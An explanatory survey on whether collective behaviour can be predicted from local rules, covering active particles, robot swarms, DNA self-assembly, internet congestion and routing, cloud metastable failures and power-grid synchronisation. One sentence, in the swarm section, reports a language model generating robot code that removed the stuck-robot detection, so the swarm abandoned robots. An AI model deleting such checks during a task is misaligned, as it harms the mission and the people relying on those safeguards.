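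Geyer and colleagues tracked the natural fluctuations in a channel of about three million beads and found both kinds of wave in every direction. With σ and λ fitted at each of three densities, the general theory's formula matched the measured wave speeds at all angles. The researchers also calculated σ and λ from the forces between beads, with no adjustable parameters. This calculation agreed well with the fitted values for σ and gave the right order of magnitude for λ, but it predicted that some waves would die away three times as fast as they did.

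### Clusters without attraction

Self-propelled particles can also gather without attracting or aligning with one another. Julien Tailleur and Michael Cates predicted this in *Statistical Mechanics of Interacting Run-and-Tumble Bacteria* (2008), and their argument applies to lifeless particles too. Self-propelled particles accumulate where they move slowly, at a density proportional to 1/speed. In equilibrium, by contrast, thicker liquid in one corner of a dish slows particles there without raising their density. If crowding also slows self-propelled particles, they accumulate further, creating a feedback loop.

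Suppose the density in one place rises by 1% and this reduces the speed there by s%. The slower speed then supports a density about s% higher, so s is the feedback gain. If s is above 1, the uniform state is unstable and the particles separate into a dense phase and a sparse one. For example, if speed falls linearly with density and reaches zero at some maximum density, s passes 1 at half that maximum.

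Buttinoni and colleagues observed such a separation in *Dynamical clustering and phase separation in suspensions of self-propelled colloidal particles* (2013). They used beads half-coated with carbon in a mixture of water and lutidine, an oily liquid. Light warms the carbon, the water and lutidine separate next to it, and the bead moves at a speed proportional to the brightness. Beads that collide block one another until they turn away. If more beads arrive before that happens, a cluster grows.

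*Active colloidal suspensions* (2014) reports that when beads covered about 10% of the surface, they formed small clusters that constantly exchanged beads. At higher densities, they formed a few large, slow clusters surrounded by a thin gas. Bright light can make the beads attract each other, but the experimenters kept the light far too dim for that. The prediction came five years before the experiment, but the two agree only qualitatively. For instance, ordinary phase separation should end with one large cluster instead of a few.

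### The low-rattling principle

Flocking and clustering each needed their own theory, but in 2021 Pavel Chvykov, Jeremy England and colleagues proposed a more general principle that a driven collective spends most of its time in the arrangements where the driving shakes it least. They call the amount of shaking "rattling". They measure it by putting the collective in an arrangement q, recording how its coordinates change over many short runs, and calculating the covariance matrix C of the coordinates' velocities. The rattling is R = ½ ln det C, and the probability of finding the collective near q is roughly proportional to e^(−γR), where γ is a constant of about 1.

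The idea resembles the first step in the clustering argument, since a system that moves at random spends more time where it moves slowly. The effect can be very strong if the system has many coordinates. Three robots on a table have nine, two for each robot's position and one for its orientation. If some arrangement halves the random speed of all nine independently, e^(−R) rises by a factor of 2⁹ = 512.

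Chvykov and colleagues tested the principle on three small robots inside a ring. Each had a body and two motor-driven arms and could travel only by pushing against the others. When the robots repeated a fixed pattern of arm movements, the group settled for long periods into a few regular "dances" that nobody had programmed. These dances had low rattling. A different arm pattern favoured different dances, and making the arm movements more random weakened the order.

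The derivation assumes that the collective's motion is complicated enough to look random, so Chvykov and colleagues do not expect the principle to hold for every driven system. Applying the principle also requires measuring or simulating the rattling of each arrangement, because rattling can't be read directly from the local rule. Jacob Calvert and Dana Randall clarified in 2024 when the principle works. The share of time a system spends in an arrangement depends on how long each visit lasts and how often the system arrives there. Rattling accounts only for the length of visits, so the principle can fail if some calm arrangements are very hard to reach.

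## Can robots and molecules be given rules that guarantee a collective result?

Engineers can give robots and molecules local rules that provably lead to a chosen result, but the proofs cover idealised parts. Real robots slip, stall and push one another, and real molecules sometimes stick in the wrong place. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, call the search for such rules the inverse problem, because the designer starts from the result and works back to the rules. They considered it even less understood than prediction. It is difficult partly because different rules can lead to the same result and the same rule can lead to different results, as Hagh points out in *From Local Rules to Global Behavior* for agents that build structures from fibres.

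### Traffic rules for builders

Werfel and colleagues solved the inverse problem for small robots that build with foam bricks. The robots climb over the structure and respond to the bricks already there, much as termites respond to changes other termites make to a mound. A user specifies the structure, and a program called a compiler turns it into a map. The map gives the final height of each stack of bricks and a one-way direction of travel between neighbouring stacks. Every robot carries the same map and follows the same rule.

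A robot with a brick may add it to the stack it has just crossed if three conditions hold:

- The stack is below its final height.
- Each stack that leads into it is either higher or finished.
- Each stack that it leads to has the same height, unless the final step between the two will be too high for robots to use.

In one example, robots travel from left to right along a row of three stacks that should end up 1, 2 and 1 bricks high, and only the first brick is in place. The first new brick goes on the middle stack, making the heights 1, 1 and 0. Putting the next brick there too would leave a two-brick drop to the empty third stack, which a robot can't climb down. That brick therefore goes on the third stack, and the last one completes the middle.

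Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following this rule will complete any structure for which the compiler finds a map, although they may add the bricks in many different orders. The main step is to show that, until the structure is finished, at least one stack can take a brick. A blocked stack is waiting for an unfinished neighbour. It waits for a neighbour further along the route only if that neighbour is lower, and for one earlier on the route only if the two have the same height. Heights therefore never rise along a chain of waiting stacks. The chain could return to its starting point only if every step led to an earlier stack, which would require a loop in the traffic directions, and the compiler allows no loops. The chain must therefore end at a stack that can take a brick.

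The guarantee assumes that robots can climb one brick at a time, keep their distance from one another and never lose track of their position, and that bricks stay where robots put them. It also requires that no robot has to force a brick between two others, so each row must grow outwards from a single brick. Some structures have no map that meets these conditions. The compiler can detect this by trying every set of directions, but in the worst case the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of stacks.

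In a test, one of Werfel and colleagues' three robots built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours. Three of its 30 attempts to attach a brick failed, as did 4 of its 240 quarter-turns on top of bricks. The experimenters had to put the robot back on the ground and reset it six times, after errors that included dust on a sensor and a fall. If one attachment in ten fails, the chance of placing 50 bricks in a row without a failure is about 0.5%. The Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* stresses that losing a robot does not affect the others. This is true if the robot leaves, but Werfel and colleagues list complete breakdowns and misaligned bricks among the failures their robots could not yet handle.

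### A thousand robots form a shape

Such failures matter more in a large group. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal programmed 1,024 robots called Kilobots to arrange themselves into a given shape. A Kilobot is about 3 cm wide, slides on vibrating legs, and exchanges infrared messages with others up to 10 cm away. It can measure a neighbour's distance but not its direction.

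Four stationary robots mark where the shape should begin. Robots at the edge of the waiting crowd set off a few at a time and follow the edge until they reach the shape. A moving robot works out its position from its distances to at least three stationary robots whose positions are already known. Once inside the shape, it stops when it is about to leave, or when it reaches a stationary robot that is the same number of message steps from the start. This fills the shape in layers. The designers proved that this works for any shape without holes, with some restrictions that keep the edges passable.

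The full swarm formed two shapes without human intervention, each in about 12 hours. But the robots also behaved in ways that idealised models had not predicted. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots. Some robots bumped into the waiting crowd and made its edge jagged, which led to more collisions. Small errors in position added up and warped the finished shapes.

Rare faults become common at this scale. If each robot stalled once in 1,000 hours, about 12 would stall during a 12-hour run, and a single stalled robot can block everyone behind it. The designers therefore had robots check one another. If a robot should be moving but its distance to its neighbours stops changing, it can restart its motors or signal the others to go round it. In *Autonomous robots* (2014), an account from Harvard, Nagpal says that a simulation "can only go so far" and that tests on real robots helped the team recognise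 and prevent failures at large scales.

### Clustering without computation

A designer can also aim for a result that is almost certain rather than guaranteed. *Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes* (Li, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) does this for particles that are meant to either gather or scatter. Each particle occupies a point on a triangular grid. From time to time it picks a neighbouring point at random and, if that point is free, moves there with probability λ⁻ⁿ, where n is its current number of neighbours. With λ = 4, the probability of moving to a free point is 1 for a particle with no neighbours, 1/4 for a particle with one and 1/64 for a particle with three.

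In the long run, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the control parameter λ raised to the number of neighbouring pairs in it. Compact clusters have the most pairs, but particles can be scattered in far more ways. Which matters more depends on λ. Li and colleagues proved that when λ is above 5.66, a large enough number of particles will almost certainly form a dense region with a short boundary and few particles outside it. When λ is between 0.98 and 1.02, they will almost certainly stay dispersed.

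The theorem does not cover values of λ between 1.02 and 5.66. Li and colleagues used a continuum model to estimate that the transition is at about λ = 1.33. This is probably too low, since 400 particles in their simulation stayed dispersed at λ = 1.5. The particles are equivalent to an Ising magnet in which occupied points are up spins and empty points are down spins. The exact solution for that magnet gives a threshold of λ = 3 for a half-full triangular grid.

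To test the theory, Li and colleagues built BOBbots, simple 4 cm robot pucks with a vibrating motor and brushes for feet. They don't compute or communicate. Each has loose magnets around its edge that turn so that they always attract its neighbours. A BOBbot with more neighbours therefore breaks away less easily, and the strength of the magnets takes the place of λ. Thirty BOBbots stayed scattered when the magnets pulled with a force equal to the weight of 5 grams, and clustered at 19 grams. ASU News' *Greater than the sum of its parts* explains that the change came suddenly at a threshold as the magnets got stronger, as the theory predicted. Clustered BOBbots also pushed a box farther, typically 7.9 cm in 12 minutes, compared with 0.9 cm for scattered ones.

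For a closer comparison, Li and colleagues simulated the BOBbots' physics and measured how often a robot gained or lost neighbours, which gave them a value of λ for each magnet strength. With these values, the share of robots in the largest cluster closely followed the algorithm's curve, but the clusters were less compact than predicted. In theory, a cluster with four times as many robots should have a perimeter twice as long, but in simulations of 400 robots it was about 2.5 times as long. Walls and the BOBbots' tendency to move in circles rather than at random may each explain part of the difference.

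Because of those circles, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to BOBbots. Li and colleagues also obtained the conversion from robots that were already interacting, so the theory did not predict which magnets would be strong enough. But the proof that two phases exist still works if each chance of breaking away differs from λ⁻ⁿ by a limited factor, which helps to explain why uneven magnets and motors did not prevent the transition.

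### Molecules that sort

DNA tiles are small pieces of DNA with four binding sites, each of which sticks to a site with the matching sequence. Erik Winfree showed in the 1990s that such tiles can in principle carry out any computation as they assemble. At the right temperature, a tile that matches at only one site soon falls off, while a tile that matches at two stays. A tile therefore stays attached only where two earlier tiles provide its inputs, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which tiles arrive.

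Rothemund, Papadakis and Winfree (2004), in *Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA Sierpinski Triangles*, used DNA tiles that follow the cellular automaton Rule 90. The rule needs four types of tile, one for each combination of the two neighbours' states. The crystals contained recognisable pieces of the Rule 90 pattern with 100 to 200 correct tiles. Between 1% and 10% of the tiles were wrong, whereas the model of tile growth predicted 0.1% to 1%.

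*Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly* (Woods, Doty and colleagues, 2019) reports a set of 355 DNA tiles that can process six bits in about 18 trillion (2⁴⁴) different ways. To program a circuit, the experimenters choose about 100 of the tiles and mix them with a seed that carries the input. The tiles grow from the seed into a tube, and the pattern along the tube records the computation.

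One of the circuits sorts the bits so that all the 1s end up at the top. It compares neighbouring bits and swaps them if a 0 is above a 1. For the third and fourth bits, for example, there is a tile whose input sites match "0 in third place" and "1 in fourth place". Its output sites present "1 in third place" and "0 in fourth place" to the next tiles. Three other tiles cover the other possible inputs for this pair. The circuit alternates between two sets of pairs:

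| Pairs compared | Bits from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| Input | 000101 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 001010 |
| 2–3, 4–5 | 010100 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 101000 |
| 2–3, 4–5 | 110000 |

After that, every pair is in order and the tube keeps copying 110000.

Woods and colleagues reduced errors by replacing each of these tiles with a block of four "proofreading" tiles, so that one wrong tile is likely to fit badly with the next and fall off. They built 21 circuits, including one that recognises multiples of 3 and a three-cell version of Rule 110, and all 21 worked the first time. They knew of only three interesting circuits when they ordered the DNA and devised or discovered the other 18 later, so they had not tuned the tiles for those 18.

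Across all the circuits, there were 1,419 observed errors in about 4.6 million tile attachments, or 0.03%, which was within a factor of two of the estimate from physical theory. Only 61% of the seeds grew tubes. A single error can also change the answer. In one sorting tube, a wrong tile introduced an extra 1, which the circuit then correctly moved to the top. Sorting takes up to three layers of the circuit, or roughly 90 tiles, so about one tube in 40 should contain an error before sorting finishes. The tiles' logic therefore guarantees the right answer only if every tile attaches correctly, which the chemistry makes likely but not certain.

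### The same program on different robots

Hardware can change collective behaviour even when every robot runs its program correctly. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) ran the same code on small tabletop robots, flying robots and human-sized wheeled robots. In one behaviour, called Fireworks, the robots repeatedly move away from the centre of the group and back. A cycle took 12.0 seconds on the tabletop robots, 26.9 seconds on the flying robots and 7.6 seconds on the wheeled ones.

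Most of the difference between the flying and the large robots came from a counter that the program uses to reverse direction after a fixed number of control steps. A full cycle takes about 158 steps. The large robots ran 21 steps a second and the flying ones 5.9, so a cycle took about 7.5 seconds on the large robots and 26.8 seconds on the flying ones. Measuring the time between reversals in seconds instead of steps should remove most of this difference.

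Other differences would be harder to correct. In another behaviour, each robot moves to keep a set distance from the others. The tabletop robots settled into an almost motionless formation, the large robots formed a slowly drifting grid, and the flying robots never settled. A designer who had seen only one of these platforms would have wrongly predicted how the other two would behave.

Several physical effects can cause such changes. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), which reports tests on eight small wheeled robots, lists sensor noise, position errors, communication delays and imprecise motors. Robots also differ from one another, and collisions and friction are hard to simulate accurately. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the simulation left out a safety system that stops real robots from colliding.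 When gathering, the real robots stopped farther apart than the simulated ones. But they did better than in simulation on a task that required speed control, apparently because of the safety system.

Designers can respond by measuring the real robots and then making the simulated ones less capable than the measurements suggest, a method described in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025). A behaviour that still works in this simulation is more likely to work on the real robots. If it fails on them, the designers improve either the robots or the simulator, whichever is easier.

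The robots can also change their rules while they work, and a proof about the original program would not cover the new one. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025), a robot requests new code from a language model when the swarm gets stuck, and the code spreads from robot to robot. Missions succeeded 85% of the time, and the method worked in a demonstration with six real robots. However, the language model once removed the code that detected stuck robots, and the swarm left some of them behind.

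### Proof and automated search

Computers can also search for local rules by trying many candidates. In 2014 Gauci and colleagues looked for a very simple rule that would make robots gather. Each robot has two wheels and a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. A rule consists of four numbers, the speeds of the left and right wheels when the sensor detects nothing and when it detects a robot. A search through the possible values found that (−0.7, −1, 1, −1) worked best. With this rule, a robot reverses in a circle until it detects another robot and then turns on the spot. Groups usually gathered, both in simulation and on real robots, and Gauci and colleagues proved that the rule works for two robots.

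Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* that the rule can fail for any number of robots above three, although it had seemed likely to always work for larger groups too. If robots start in back-to-back pairs, none detects another, so all try to reverse and each blocks its partner for ever. Real robots escape because collisions and slipping push them out of line. In simulations of 10 to 100 robots, groups still gathered when sensors were wrong up to about 5% of the time, but higher error rates increasingly prevented it.

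In *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, Steinberg and Solovey (2025) then proved that no choice of the four numbers works for every group size and starting position. They sorted the rules into 36 types and found a way for each to fail. For example, if each robot drives straight backwards when it detects another, two robots that start face to face will move apart for ever.

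They also found a gap in the proof for two robots. When a robot detects nothing, it reverses round a circle whose radius depends on its wheel speeds and on the 5.1 cm between its wheels:

(5.1/2) × (1 + 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 14.45 cm.

Two robots can follow the same circle without ever detecting each other. Changing one wheel's speed setting from 0.7 to 0.18 shrinks the circle's radius to 3.67 cm, slightly less than the radius of a robot, so two robots no longer fit on it. The new rule worked in every test, but Steinberg and Solovey could not prove that it always works. They found another rule that provably brings two robots together. Under that rule, a robot turns on the spot until it detects the other, then drives forward.

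The impossibility proof assumes that robots never slip, push one another or misread their sensors. The rule found by search can still be useful, but its success on real robots depends on such disturbances.

Larger searches are even harder to check. Many researchers use simulated evolution to adjust the neural networks that control the robots. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared the leading methods of this kind. The networks did well in simulation but not on real robots, and the methods' ranking in simulation did not carry over. *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* discusses one explanation, that the search fits the rules too closely to the simulator, including features that real robots don't share. According to *Artificial Collective Intelligence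 Engineering* (2023), a method called AutoMoDe tries to avoid this by searching only through combinations of ready-made behaviours. This gives the search less freedom to fit the simulator's quirks.

A search can find rules for tasks that nobody has a theory for, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work. A proof does, but someone must first find a rule simple enough to reason about. The compiler for the brick-building robots combines the two methods. It searches through many sets of traffic directions and checks each one against conditions proven to ensure that the robots will finish.

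## Was the behaviour of the internet and cloud services predicted from their protocols?

Engineers have predicted a good deal of the internet's behaviour from its protocols, but mostly after a failure had shown them what to look for. They can calculate the speed of a typical connection and guarantee that certain routing policies will settle on stable routes. Cloud services are harder to predict. An overload in one service can outlast its cause and spread to others, and with current tools engineers can predict this only for small parts of a system.

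### The collapse of 1986

The internet carries data in packets. Under its main transport protocol, TCP, the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender retransmits any packet that goes unacknowledged for too long. Routers queue packets when a link is busy and drop them when the queue is full.

In October 1986 the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) blamed the timers that trigger retransmission. The TCP standard suggested waiting about twice the average round-trip time for an acknowledgement. But round-trip times become much more variable as a network fills up, and can vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity. Jacobson estimated that such a timer works only at loads of up to 30%. At higher loads, senders retransmitted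 packets that were only waiting in a queue. The copies lengthened the queue, which delayed more packets and led to more copies.

Almost three years earlier, *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) had described the same loop and called it congestion collapse. Nagle worked on a private network at Ford Aerospace with slow, busy links. The team there deliberately made it collapse, and it stayed collapsed, sending every packet several times and delivering a small fraction of its normal throughput. Nagle warned that the much larger ARPANET had been safe only because of its spare capacity and built-in flow control, and that it could no longer rely on them. More memory in the routers would make a collapse worse, because longer queues mean longer delays and more copies. The paper correctly predicted that the wider internet was at risk, but it gave no date and drew on a failure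 that Nagle had already seen at Ford Aerospace.

Jacobson described the loop with a simple equation. If N is the load from new traffic and L the average queue length in one time interval, the queue length in the next is

N + γL,

where γ is the feedback gain, which includes the retransmissions that the old queue causes. If γ is 0.5, the queue settles at 2N. If γ is above 1, it grows exponentially, so senders have to slow down exponentially too. Jacobson therefore had each sender halve its window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once, whenever a packet is lost. Otherwise the window grows by one packet per round trip. It grows slowly because a link is easy to overload and takes a long time to recover. Jacobson also improved the timers and made new connections start with a window of one packet.

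To test these changes, Jacobson sent four large files at once over a link that could not carry them all at full speed. With the old rules, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions, and a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the new rules, 89 of 8,281 were. Jacobson acknowledged that parts of the design rested on rough arguments, and wrote that the one-packet increase was "almost certainly too large".

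### A formula for throughput

The new rule was simple enough that Mathis, Semke and colleagues could derive the throughput of a long connection from its round-trip time and the share p of packets it loses. They published the derivation in 1997 in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*.

Suppose the network drops exactly one packet in every 1/p. The window climbs to some maximum W, a loss halves it, and it climbs back by one packet per round trip, which takes W/2 round trips. The average window is 3W/4, so the sender transmits 3W/4 × W/2 = 3W²/8 packets per cycle. This must equal 1/p, so W = √(8/(3p)). Throughput is the average window times the packet size, divided by the round-trip time:

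throughput = 1.22 × packet size / (round-trip time × √p),

where 1.22 is √(3/2). For 1,460-byte packets, a round trip of 100 milliseconds and 1% loss, the window moves between about 8 and 16 packets and the throughput is about 1.4 megabits a second. If the receiver acknowledges only every second packet, as many do, the window climbs half as fast. The constant then drops to 0.87 and the throughput to about 1.0 megabits a second.

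In simulations, the formula predicted throughput well for loss rates below about 1%. At higher rates its predictions were too high, because a sender that loses several packets at once may have to stop and wait for a timer. Mathis and colleagues also found that the formula fit poorly unless the round-trip time included queueing delays.

This means that the formula does not start from the local rule alone, since both the loss rate and the queueing delay depend on what the other senders do. For a single shared link, we can close this gap by turning the formula round. If n similar connections share a link of capacity C equally, each gets C/n, and the loss rate must be

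p = 1.5 × (n × packet size / (C × round-trip time))².

Doubling the number of connections therefore quadruples the loss rate, if the round-trip time stays the same. For a link of 100 megabits a second, with the packet size and round-trip time above, the formula gives a loss rate of 1% with 70 connections and 4% with 140, but it is no longer reliable by the time losses reach 4%.

The formula also applies only to senders that follow Jacobson's rule. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, researchers realised in the 1990s that increasing delay signals congestion earlier than loss does, and newer methods such as Google's BBR take delay into account. Mathis and Mahdavi, who helped develop the formula, published *Deprecating the TCP macroscopic model* in 2019.

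In 1998 Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan proved a more general result for whole networks, in which senders increase their rates steadily and reduce them in proportion to the congestion signals they receive. No sender knows the layout of the network, but their rates approach the set that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates within the capacity of the links. Suppose one connection crosses two links of capacity 1, and each link also carries one short connection. The long connection then gets 1/3 and each short one 2/3. The network could carry more in total by shutting out the long connection, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the optimum always gives every connection a rate above zero. The proof assumes that the signals arrive without delay. With delays, senders that react too strongly can make the rates oscillate.

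### Routers that fall into step

Routers regularly send one another updates about the destinations they can reach. In 1994 Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson showed that these updates can become synchronized, even though each router has its own timer.

In their model, a router restarts its timer only after it has processed all waiting updates. If two routers' updates overlap, both routers finish processing and restart their timers at the same moment. A group of synchronised routers has more updates to process than a single router, so its cycle is longer. Its updates come later each round until they overlap with those of other routers, which then join the group. On NEARnet, a network in New England, synchronised updates caused bursts of packet loss every 90 seconds.

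Adding a random amount to each timer prevents this synchronisation, if the amount is large enough. Suppose 20 routers are in step and each update takes 0.1 seconds to process. The first router to send leaves the group if its timer expires more than 0.1 seconds before any other. If each timer varies by up to 0.1 seconds either way, the probability of this is (1 − 0.1/0.2)²⁰, or about one in a million per round. With one round every two minutes, it takes about four years on average for a router to leave. If the timers vary by up to a second either way, the probability is (1 − 0.1/2)²⁰, or 36%. Floyd and Jacobson recommended a variation of at least ten times the processing time, which is one second in this example. They also found that the shift between unsynchronised and synchronised updates is a sharp phase transition, so adding a single router can synchronise a whole network.

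### Routes that never settle

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and each chooses its routes by its own policy. Some combinations of policies have no stable outcome. Suppose networks A, B and C each have a direct link to a destination, but A prefers to go through B, B through C, and C through A, and none accepts a route through both of the others. Each network then goes through its preferred neighbour when that neighbour is using its direct link, and otherwise uses its own direct link. In a stable state, direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around the ring, which is possible with four networks but not with three, so A, B and C keep switching routes for ever.

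Checking whether an arbitrary set of policies has a stable outcome is computationally very hard, and most networks keep their policies private anyway. Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford found a way round this in 2001. They proved that routes always settle, whatever order the messages arrive in, if three conditions hold:

- No network is, directly or through others, a paying customer of itself.
- Each network prefers routes through its customers to all other routes.
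- Each network passes on routes that it learned from a provider or an equal partner only to its customers.

Under these conditions, routes through customers depend only on networks further down the hierarchy, so they settle first, from the bottom up. The remaining routes then settle from the top down. The ring of three breaks the conditions. If the destination is a customer of all three networks, A may prefer the route through B only if B is also A's customer. By the same rule, C would have to be B's customer and A would have to be C's, which would make A its own indirect customer.

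Networks have a commercial reason to follow the conditions, since they earn money from traffic to their customers and usually pay for traffic through their providers. But the protocol does not enforce the conditions, so the guarantee holds only as long as operators follow them.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Engineers who run cloud services still see failures much like the collapse of 1986. Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, named them after the metastable states of physics, such as that of a magnet stuck against its bias. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Nagle's stable collapse fits this description. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because control engineers and others had long known of such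 problems.

Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A server handles three requests per round. If more than four requests are waiting, clients send up to three copies, which join the queue two rounds later. After a single burst, with no new requests at all, the number waiting is:

| Round | Burst of 9 | Burst of 10 |
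|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 |

After the larger burst, the server handles three requests in every round and three copies replace them, so the queue never empties. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that in models of this kind, a metastable state requires a feedback loop. They also gave a procedure that finds every such state by comparing runs of the model that start in different states and receive the same input. This example has at most 176 states, but a system of twenty queues, each holding up to 99 requests, would have 10⁴⁰, far too many to search.

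In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, though some reports were so vague that they had to use their judgement. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and most of the outages lasted for hours.

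Operators often accept the risk because it saves money. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a database can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes how a fault in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, spread to several other systems. The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. One program writes plans that list the addresses of DynamoDB's servers. For reliability, AWS runs three copies of a second program that puts the plans into effect.

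That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its own. The other copy, which was deleting old plans, then deleted this one even though it was now in use. This left DynamoDB without any listed addresses, and the automation could not repair the record. Engineers restored the record by 2:25 a.m.

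By then the fault had affected EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and has to check the server every few minutes to keep it. EC2 can't start new machines on a server without a lease. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before finishing, and it queued new ones. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management computers, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault ended.

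The recovery caused further trouble. Another system had a backlog of network settings to send out, so new machines started without a working connection. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, run regular health checks. These checks began to alternate between failing and passing, so healthy equipment was repeatedly taken out of service and put back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which set off an automatic failover that removed even more capacity. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m. The event lasted about 14 and a half hours, although the fault that triggered it lasted little more than two and a half.

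### What engineers can foresee

The original fault depended on an unlikely coincidence of timing, and nobody could have predicted when it would happen. But the collapse of the lease system follows from two quantities that engineers can measure in advance: how long the software needs to work through a full queue, and how long each attempt may take before it times out.

Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) described tools that AWS was developing to find such weaknesses. A mathematical model first scans many settings within seconds. Slower, more realistic simulations then check the suspicious ones, and engineers finally run stress tests on the real service. In one example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5, and clients retry after 5 seconds. The model predicted that after a surge the server would probably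 not recover with a queue limit of 150 requests but would recover with a limit of 35. Simulations of a ten-minute surge confirmed both predictions. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so requests time out before the server reaches them, while a full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds. The larger queue made the system less safe, as Nagle had warned about routers.

The models can also estimate how long a failure will last. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) modelled a server that handles 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Without retries, a queue of 100 would empty in about 200 seconds. With retries, a simulated queue was still full 600 seconds after a surge. The model predicted that cutting arrivals to 8 a second would let the server recover quickly, and a simulation confirmed this. Alvaro and colleagues proved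 that a full queue in their model always empties eventually, but the expected time to empty rises steeply once the queue is long enough for many requests to time out. To get accurate numbers, they first had to adjust the model to match short simulations.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee instead of an estimate. They argue that metastable failures arise when components that each recover well on their own disturb one another while recovering. Whether the whole system recovers then depends on the order in which the components do their work, such as whether a server in a retry storm handles original requests before retries. The researchers redesigned a server manager for a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers had kept oscillating after an incident, and proved that the new design recovers from a specified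 class of shocks. The proof doesn't require finding the weak point first, but it covers only that class of shocks. They call the method "a modest first step".

The main obstacle is still the size of real systems. Isaacs and colleagues had simulated at most three interdependent services. The October outage passed through DynamoDB, the lease software, the network settings and the health checks, and then reached many other services. Isaacs and colleagues also consider the predictions of little practical use until a test on the real system confirms them. After the outage, AWS announced additional tests of how the lease software recovers.

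## Can power grids and automated traffic be predicted from the controllers inside them?

Engineers can usually predict from the controllers in a power grid or a line of automated cars whether a small disturbance will grow or die away. They find it much harder to predict what happens once a disturbance pushes equipment to a limit or makes it switch off. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began in a grid that had passed its operators' security checks that morning.

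### Generators as coupled oscillators

An AC grid works only if all its large generators turn in step, which in Europe means at 50 cycles a second. Engineers describe each generator by an angle θ, measured against a reference that turns at exactly this rate. The angle of generator i follows the swing equation:

Mθᵢ″ = Pᵢ − Dθᵢ′ − Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ).

M is the generator's inertia, Pᵢ is the power it receives from its turbine, D is the damping and Kᵢⱼ is the most power the line between i and j can carry. A generator that gets ahead of its neighbours sends them more power, which slows it down. Simple models use the same equation for consumers, with a negative Pᵢ.

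Without the inertia term, this is the model Yoshiki Kuramoto proposed in 1975 for oscillators with different natural speeds. Kuramoto solved it for N oscillators in which every pair has coupling K/N. The order parameter r is the length of the average of N unit arrows, one pointing at each oscillator's angle. If the natural speeds follow a bell-shaped Lorentzian curve with half-width γ, r is zero until K reaches 2γ and then rises as √(1 − 2γ/K). When K is 4γ, r is 0.71 and about 22% of the oscillators are still out of step.

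A grid can't run like that, because a generator that falls out of step has to disconnect. Engineers therefore need a condition for all the generators to stay in step. Nothing accelerates in that state, so inertia doesn't affect whether it exists, and they can use the simpler model. In *Synchronization in Complex Oscillator Networks and Smart Grids* (2012), Florian Dörfler, Michael Chertkov and Francesco Bullo gave a test that requires only linear equations. The test replaces sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) with θᵢ − θⱼ, solves for the angles, and checks that the angles at the two ends of every line differ by less than 1. They proved that passing the test guarantees that such a state exists for several kinds of network, including all those without loops, and found that the test worked for almost all the random networks they tried.

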